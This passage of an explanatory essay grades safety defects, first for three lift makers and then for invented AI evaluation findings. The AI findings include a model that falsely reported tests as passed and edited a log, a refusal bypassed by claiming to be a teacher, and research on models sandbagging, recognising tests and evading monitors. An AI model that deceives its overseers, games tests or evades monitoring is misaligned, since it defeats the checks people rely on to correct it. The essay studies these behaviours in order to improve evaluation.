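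A company can avoid this by deciding how to treat the person separately from how to grade the defect. Alder can thank the tester, impose no penalty and still record that the spring could have killed somebody.

### Counting reach but not exposure

A middle position is to count how far a defect would have got but ignore how many people it actually reached. Alder would get a lower grade than Birch because its test worked. Birch would get the same grade as Cedar because its defect was caught through an apprentice's clumsiness, not by a safety check. This position fits the control principle well. It also addresses most of the arguments for grading early finds lower, since it gives credit for checks that work and directs attention to flaws that nearly got out.

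Grading a defect by its chance of escaping the checks is difficult because somebody has to estimate that chance, and the person who knows the checks best usually works for the company that benefits from a low estimate. The estimate can be badly wrong even if nobody lies. Suppose engineers try out a brake test by fitting ten bad springs, and the test catches nine. With only ten trials, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100% (a 95% confidence interval), so the chance that a bad spring escapes could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 44%. A maker that claims 1% and a critic who claims 40% could both cite this trial.

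Regulators can make these estimates harder to manipulate by assuming that the defect would have escaped unless the maker demonstrates otherwise. Sometimes that is simple, because the maker can put the bad spring back in an empty lift and run the remaining test. This won't work if the maker has already changed the test or the defect is dangerous to reproduce.

They can also compare a maker's claims with the defects that later appear in service. If its checks catch 95% of a certain kind of defect, as it claims, and caught 38 last year, there should have been about 40 in total, and about two should appear in service. If 15 appear instead, the checks caught 38 out of 53, or about 72%. This comparison takes time, depends on somebody noticing the defects in service, and is of little use for faults so rare that a maker sees one in ten years.

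The most useful record of a defect's reach is often a list of the checks it had passed and those that remained, with no probability. Birch's lifts had passed every check, so there is nothing to estimate. Alder's record would need an estimate only if somebody claimed that a later inspection would have caught the spring even without the brake test.

### The defect, the process and the response

Much of the disagreement comes from using one grade to answer different questions. People who want to ignore exposure are usually right about the defect, since finding a weak spring early does not make it stronger. They are also right that Birch's process is as bad as Cedar's. People who want to count exposure are right about the response, because Cedar has to stop its lifts today while Birch only has to stop a lorry. The argument that a check worked is also about the process, but it applies to Alder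 and not to Birch.

Separate entries would let everybody record these points:

| Entry | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Fatal fall | Fatal fall | Fatal fall |
| Exposure | No passengers | No passengers | A month of passengers |
| Reach | Stopped by the brake test | Past every check | In use |
| Process | Poor choice of spring | Poor choice of spring, and a brake test that missed it | Same as Birch |
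| Response | Repair before delivery | Stop the delivery and repair | Take the lifts out of service |

This removes most of the dispute about these three companies. But if Alder and Birch belonged to the same group and shared one team of engineers, a manager would still have to weigh severity against reach and process to decide which factory the team should visit first. Separate entries would only make that weighing visible. People would also still disagree about escape probabilities for defects found halfway through testing.

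Readers may also pick out one entry and ignore the rest, as security teams do when they treat a CVSS base score as a measure of risk. A company could quote "no passengers" in a press release, while a critic quotes "fatal fall". A scheme with separate grades should therefore specify which entry to use for each decision. For example, regulators could use the process entry to decide whether to inspect the factory and the exposure entry to decide whether to warn the public.

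The entries can also affect one another. The outcome-bias experiments suggest that a grader who has just written "no passengers" will tend to grade the process more leniently. As a precaution, someone can grade the severity and the process before learning how far the lifts got. This isn't always practical, because the test records that show why the brake test failed may also show that the lifts never left the factory.

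Comparing cases may help when the grader already knows the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Kneer and Machery involving two agents who differed only in how things had turned out. People who saw both cases tended to blame the agents equally, but people who saw only one blamed the agent more if the outcome was harmful, almost entirely because they assumed that the agent had been more negligent. A grader working on Birch could therefore also read Cedar's file, or write a version of Birch's in which the lorry had left an hour earlier, and then explain any difference in the process grade.

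## A worked grading of AI evaluation findings

Using separate entries settled most of the argument about the three lift makers. The record below adapts those entries to findings about AI models. Both the record and the three findings graded with it are invented for illustration, and no regulator or company uses the record.

| Entry | What the grader writes down | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The worst credible result if the developer shipped the model unchanged, from 1 to 4 | Whether the flaw blocks release |
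| Exposure | Who and what the flaw has affected so far, and for how long | Whether to suspend use now, and whom to tell |
| Reach | The escape probability, the planned audience, and whether the developer could withdraw the model | Whether the later checks need strengthening |
| Process | Who found the flaw, which checks missed it, and whether it has happened before | Whether to review the developer's methods and its other models |

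The consequence levels are:

1. Minor: a loss or annoyance that users can undo
2. Serious: injuries, or losses that are costly to repair
3. Grave: deaths, or lasting damage to important systems
4. Catastrophic: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, as in California's law

The consequence level is a severity rating. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses a similar rating for the impact of attacks on AI systems. It rates impact from 0 to 3, assuming the attack succeeds in a stated setting, and rates feasibility separately. Its top level covers prolonged outages and systemic loss of trust, so a grader would need to add levels for deaths.

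Test results help set the severity level, but a pass rate alone is not enough. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action an AI agent took in a test. At level 0, the agent does only what the user wanted or refuses a malicious instruction. At level 6, it might send data to an outsider and then delete the record. With one defence, the attack success rate was zero, but the agent still took an action outside its permitted scope. The scale gives only a minimum for the consequence entry, because the test environment limits what an agent can do.

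### Working out the escape probability

Suppose two checks remain before release. In trials with planted flaws, the first caught 90% of flaws of this kind and the second caught 80%.

escape probability = chance that the first check misses the flaw × chance that the second misses it too, given that the first did

If the two checks are independent, the second misses 20% of whatever the first missed:

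0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%

If the second catches nothing that the first misses:

0.1 × 1 = 0.1, or 10%

Out of 1,000 flaws, the first check catches 900 and the second, run alone, catches 800. If the checks are independent, the second catches 80 of the 100 flaws the first missed, so 20 get past both checks. But if the first check already catches every flaw the second can catch, all 100 get past both. The developer can't tell which case applies from the separate catch rates, so it has to run both checks on the same planted flaws and count those that pass both.

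If the catch rates are right, at most 10% of flaws escape both checks, because any flaw that does must get past the better one. This suggests that graders should use the better check's miss rate unless the developer can show that the other check catches flaws that the better one misses.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and 10% if they always fail together. The example is about ways to train safe models, but the same arithmetic applies to tests.

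An escape probability under 5% counts as low reach, 5% to under 50% as medium, and 50% or more as high. These thresholds are arbitrary, but they show how dependence between the checks affects the grade. The flaw above has low reach if the checks are independent and medium reach if they aren't. The developer can concentrate on repairing the flaw if its reach is low, but if it is medium or high, the developer also has to improve the later checks, since other flaws may be getting past them.

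If a factory makes 1,000 defective valves and 2% pass inspection, about 20 customers get one. But every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same flaws. If the developer plans to release it to 50 million people, a 2% escape probability means a 2% chance that all of them get the flaw and a 98% chance that none do. Multiplying the audience by the escape probability gives one million people, which is not a possible outcome, so the record lists the two separately.

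### Biological assistance in a discarded snapshot

Six of a developer's own testers spend three days with an early model snapshot in an isolated environment. They find that the model gives detailed help with making a biological weapon. The developer discards the snapshot, one of twelve from the same training run.

The consequence is Catastrophic if experts agree that the help would let a beginner succeed. The exposure is six testers for three days, with no outsiders affected. At discovery, two biology tests remained, with the catch rates used above, so the escape probability was between 2% and 10%. The company planned to serve the model to 50 million users from its own servers, so it could withdraw the model if needed.

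Discarding the snapshot brings that snapshot's escape probability close to zero unless somebody steals the file. But the other eleven snapshots were trained on the same data and probably have the same ability. The finding should therefore apply to the whole training run and stay open until the developer has tested the snapshot it intends to release.

The process entry is mostly good because a scheduled test found the problem early. It should also note that the developer's data filter may have let dangerous material through. Tse, Galeev and colleagues at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI describe filtering out such material before training as one of the most durable defences available (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Users can't reactivate an ability the model never learned, although the model can still use dangerous information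 that somebody gives it later.

### Deception in a model that staff were using

Three hundred engineers have used a new model for six weeks. One of them happens to notice that the model reported software tests as passed without running them and then edited a log to match.

The consequence is Grave because future customers include hospitals, where a false report about a software change could lead to a death. The exposure is 300 staff, six weeks of work, and all the code they accepted from the model. Some of that code may be in the systems that train the model's successor.

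The model had already passed an automated audit before staff got access. The developer planned to repeat the audit before release and then hire outside testers, who catch about half of such flaws. Because the audit has already missed this flaw, a repeat is very unlikely to catch it, so the escape probability is about 50%. Assuming a 90% catch rate for the repeat audit would give 5% (0.1 × 0.5) and make the reach medium instead of high.

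The process entry is poor, because the audit failed and an engineer found the flaw by chance. The developer should suspend staff access, check the accepted code and find out why the audit missed the behaviour. The developer could also have limited the exposure beforehand. For example, OpenAI introduced alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could run the model as a coding agent.

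### A weak refusal the day before an open-weight release

A developer has completed every scheduled check on a model and plans to publish its weights the next day. An employee writing the documentation then finds that the model refuses to write messages that trick people out of their passwords, but agrees if the user claims to be a teacher.

The consequence is Serious, and the exposure is one employee. The escape probability is 100%, because no check remained. The planned audience is anyone, and the developer could not withdraw the model. The process entry should record that the refusal tests covered only direct requests and that the defect was found by chance.

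*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that show why the last part of the reach entry matters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

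Postponing the release by a week is a small burden by comparison, but repairing the refusal may not be enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have reversed protections against misuse by training open-weight models on fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to assess what a skilled attacker with access to the weights could make the model do, not just what it does as released.

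So the developer should remove the refusals and test the model again. If the messages are no better than those from tools that anyone can already get, the refusal mostly affects casual users and the grade can stay at Serious. If the test reveals a much more dangerous ability, the finding is about that ability, so the consequence level should rise, and a better refusal won't lower it. Developers can't assume that an open-weight model is too weak for this to matter. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b only 1.2 percentage points behind a leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge.

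### Three scores, three different orders

The full grades are:

| | Biological assistance | Deception | Weak refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 4 Catastrophic | 3 Grave | 2 Serious, until a test without refusals |
| Exposure | 6 testers, 3 days | 300 staff, 6 weeks, and their code | 1 employee |
| Escape probability | 2% to 10% | About 50% | 100% |
| Planned audience | 50 million, with withdrawal possible | 50 million, with withdrawal possible | Anyone, with no withdrawal |
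| Process | Scheduled test worked; data filter in doubt | Audit failed; found by chance | Tests too narrow; found by chance |
| First action | Test the other snapshots | Suspend staff access | Postpone the release |

A manager might want one number for each finding. Here are three plausible ways to get it, using 10% for the biological assistance:

| Score | Biological assistance | Deception | Weak refusal |
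|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence level alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Consequence level × people exposed | 24 | 900 | 2 |
| Consequence level × escape probability | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2 |

Each finding ranks first on one of the scores. The last score is five times as high for the password messages as for help with a biological weapon, partly because Catastrophic counts as only twice as bad as Serious, although the numbers 1 to 4 show only the order of severity.

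*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) avoids this mistake when it grades medical advice from chatbots. It grades each answer by its most severe category of error, since severity is "ordinal, not additive", and reports the number of categories separately. Other schemes still use a combined score. *CORTEX* (2025), for example, multiplies likelihood by impact and then adjusts the result for matters such as context and governance. That may help a company compare hundreds of AI systems already in use, for which it can estimate likelihood from past incidents. For the three findings here, a combined score would hide that one calls for more tests, another for a halt to staff use and the third for a later release date.

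### When a model can tell that it is in a test

The escape probabilities above are only as accurate as the catch rates they are based on, and an AI model, unlike a brake spring, may behave differently because it is being tested.

A model may also fail to show what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that testers could not reliably tell ordinary models from models trained to hide some of their abilities.

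Models are also fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They scored each model by roughly the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

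These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly, but not whether it thinks about being tested at other times or changes its behaviour as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined, which suggests that the information is present in the model even when nobody asks for it.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, according to results quoted in thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that test awareness was not yet distorting the results much. So the effect seems real but limited, at least for that model.

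Developers can't simply discard the tests a model recognises, because the model may not mention that it recognises them. Anthropic reports that the test awareness of its Mythos 5 model is significant and "not always verbalized". Transformer, a news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to. Without such instructions, it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. A monitor that reads Astra's reasoning is still worth having, but graders should give it less credit as a later check than they would with Sol.

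Test awareness makes checks miss the same flaws. Suppose the catch rates are still 90% and 80%, but 8 flaws in every 100 appear only when the model takes its situation to be real, so both tests miss them. Of the other 92, the first test misses 2 and the second misses 12. If these misses are independent, about 0.3 flaws get past both tests (2 × 12 ÷ 92). The escape probability is then 8.3% instead of 2%, and adding similar tests cannot bring it below 8%.

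A different kind of check, such as monitored staff use or replays of real work, could do so because it looks less like a test, though staff use increases exposure. Developers could also follow the advice of Li and colleagues and report how recognisable each test is alongside its result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that they should specify which kind of awareness they measured. A grader could then give no extra credit to a second test that a model recognises as easily as the first.

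### When the same kind of AI marks every test

Developers often use AI models to grade test results, and these graders can share blind spots. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, a panel of leading models rated the severity of an agent's actions, and its ratings closely matched those from a fixed set of rules. But the whole panel tended to miss sequences in which each step was worse than the one before. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, criticizes Anthropic for evaluating Opus 4.8 largely with models from the same family, because their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

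Using models from several companies helps, but probably less than it would if their errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a preprint by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. The figure may not apply to grading misbehaviour, which is a different task from writing programs.

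The best safeguard is to include a grader that is not a language model. Fixed rules can check a log for a deleted record every time, and people can read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI graders passed.

### A repair that works only on the original test

If a welder replaces a cracked pipe, the crack is gone. Retraining a model may instead leave the flaw in place under narrower conditions.

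In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. They then tried to repair the model with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. After this, the model looked almost entirely normal on the standard questions. But when they asked for answers in the form of computer code, which resembled the bad training data, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as on the standard questions.

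A rate of 0.41% is easy to miss. A tester who asked 100 questions in the right format would have a 66% chance of seeing no bad answers, and would need to ask about 730 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If customers later asked a million such questions, they would get about 4,100 bad answers.

A flaw can also go unnoticed when bad data is mixed into the training set from the start. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a fifth of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of them when it had to use the code format.

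The experiments were small and artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and the repairs did reduce the misbehaviour. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) also reports a partial success with AI agents that had learned to break rules for gain. Those given further safety training broke the rules less often than those that only had more practice at the task.

The record should list a repair as provisional until the developer has repeated the original test and tried variations similar to the conditions in which the flaw first appeared. For the deceptive model, that means long coding tasks with access to logs, not just a questionnaire about honesty. The developer should also state how many trials it ran, so that readers can estimate how often a remaining fault could occur.

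### Who should assign the grade

The developer's testers know the most about exposure and process, so they should fill in those entries. If their bonuses or deadlines depend on the release, someone else should make the final decision on consequence and escape probability. That could be staff with no stake in the release date for ordinary findings, and an outside evaluator for anything Grave or Catastrophic.

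Outside evaluators have less time than the developer and see less. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI limited the outside reviewers to one week of events. An evaluator should therefore be able to read the raw logs and choose which flaws to plant when measuring catch rates. If the evaluator and the developer still disagree, the record should keep both grades and the reasons for them, because an average would hide the disagreement.

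Four entries each may be too many for the thousands of small faults that turn up in testing. A developer could give Minor findings one line each and review them together every month, which would still reveal a trend. A range is enough for the escape probability, since nobody knows it to the nearest percent. If the range crosses a threshold, the grader should use the higher rating until somebody has better evidence.

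### When to revise it

The developer has to assign a first grade, even a rough one, before the next step towards release. It should keep that grade unchanged and add later grades beneath it, as engineers do with the initial risk under MIL-STD-882E.

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to the training data, later training methods, design, tools or form of release. These changes are also good reasons to revise a grade. If the developer of the discarded snapshot later published weights from the same training run, the planned audience would grow from 50 million users to anyone, and the developer could no longer withdraw the model. The consequence might not change, but the reach entry would be badly out of date.

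Test results may also need correction. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and six days later added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". On 22 September it corrected the results of a health evaluation that it had set up wrongly. A grade based on the original results would have needed review.

### How a developer could game it

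Most of the tricks lower one entry without making the model any safer.

| What the developer could do | Best available safeguard |
|---|---|
| Schedule several weak tests to lower the escape probability | Credit only the best one, unless trials on planted flaws show that the others catch more |
| Close a finding by discarding the snapshot | Keep it open for the whole training run and any model trained on the snapshot's output |
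| Split one serious flaw into several small ones | Grade related findings together by the worst result, and report how many there are |
| Announce a small audience and expand it after release | Revise the reach entry before every expansion |
| Call a dangerous ability a weak refusal | Test the model with its refusals removed |
| Train the model to pass the exact test it failed | Let an outsider keep some versions of the test secret |

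OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra use a version of the last safeguard. OpenAI says half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. But OpenAI chose both attackers, so a secret test by an outsider would be more convincing.

A developer that avoids looking for flaws is harder to deal with. The developer should have to list every test it ran, including those that found nothing, with the number of trials and the share of planted flaws each test caught. An outside evaluator could then compare the list with what similar developers test and run any missing tests. This would stop an untested model from looking safer than a tested one, though it won't reveal kinds of flaws that nobody has thought to test for.
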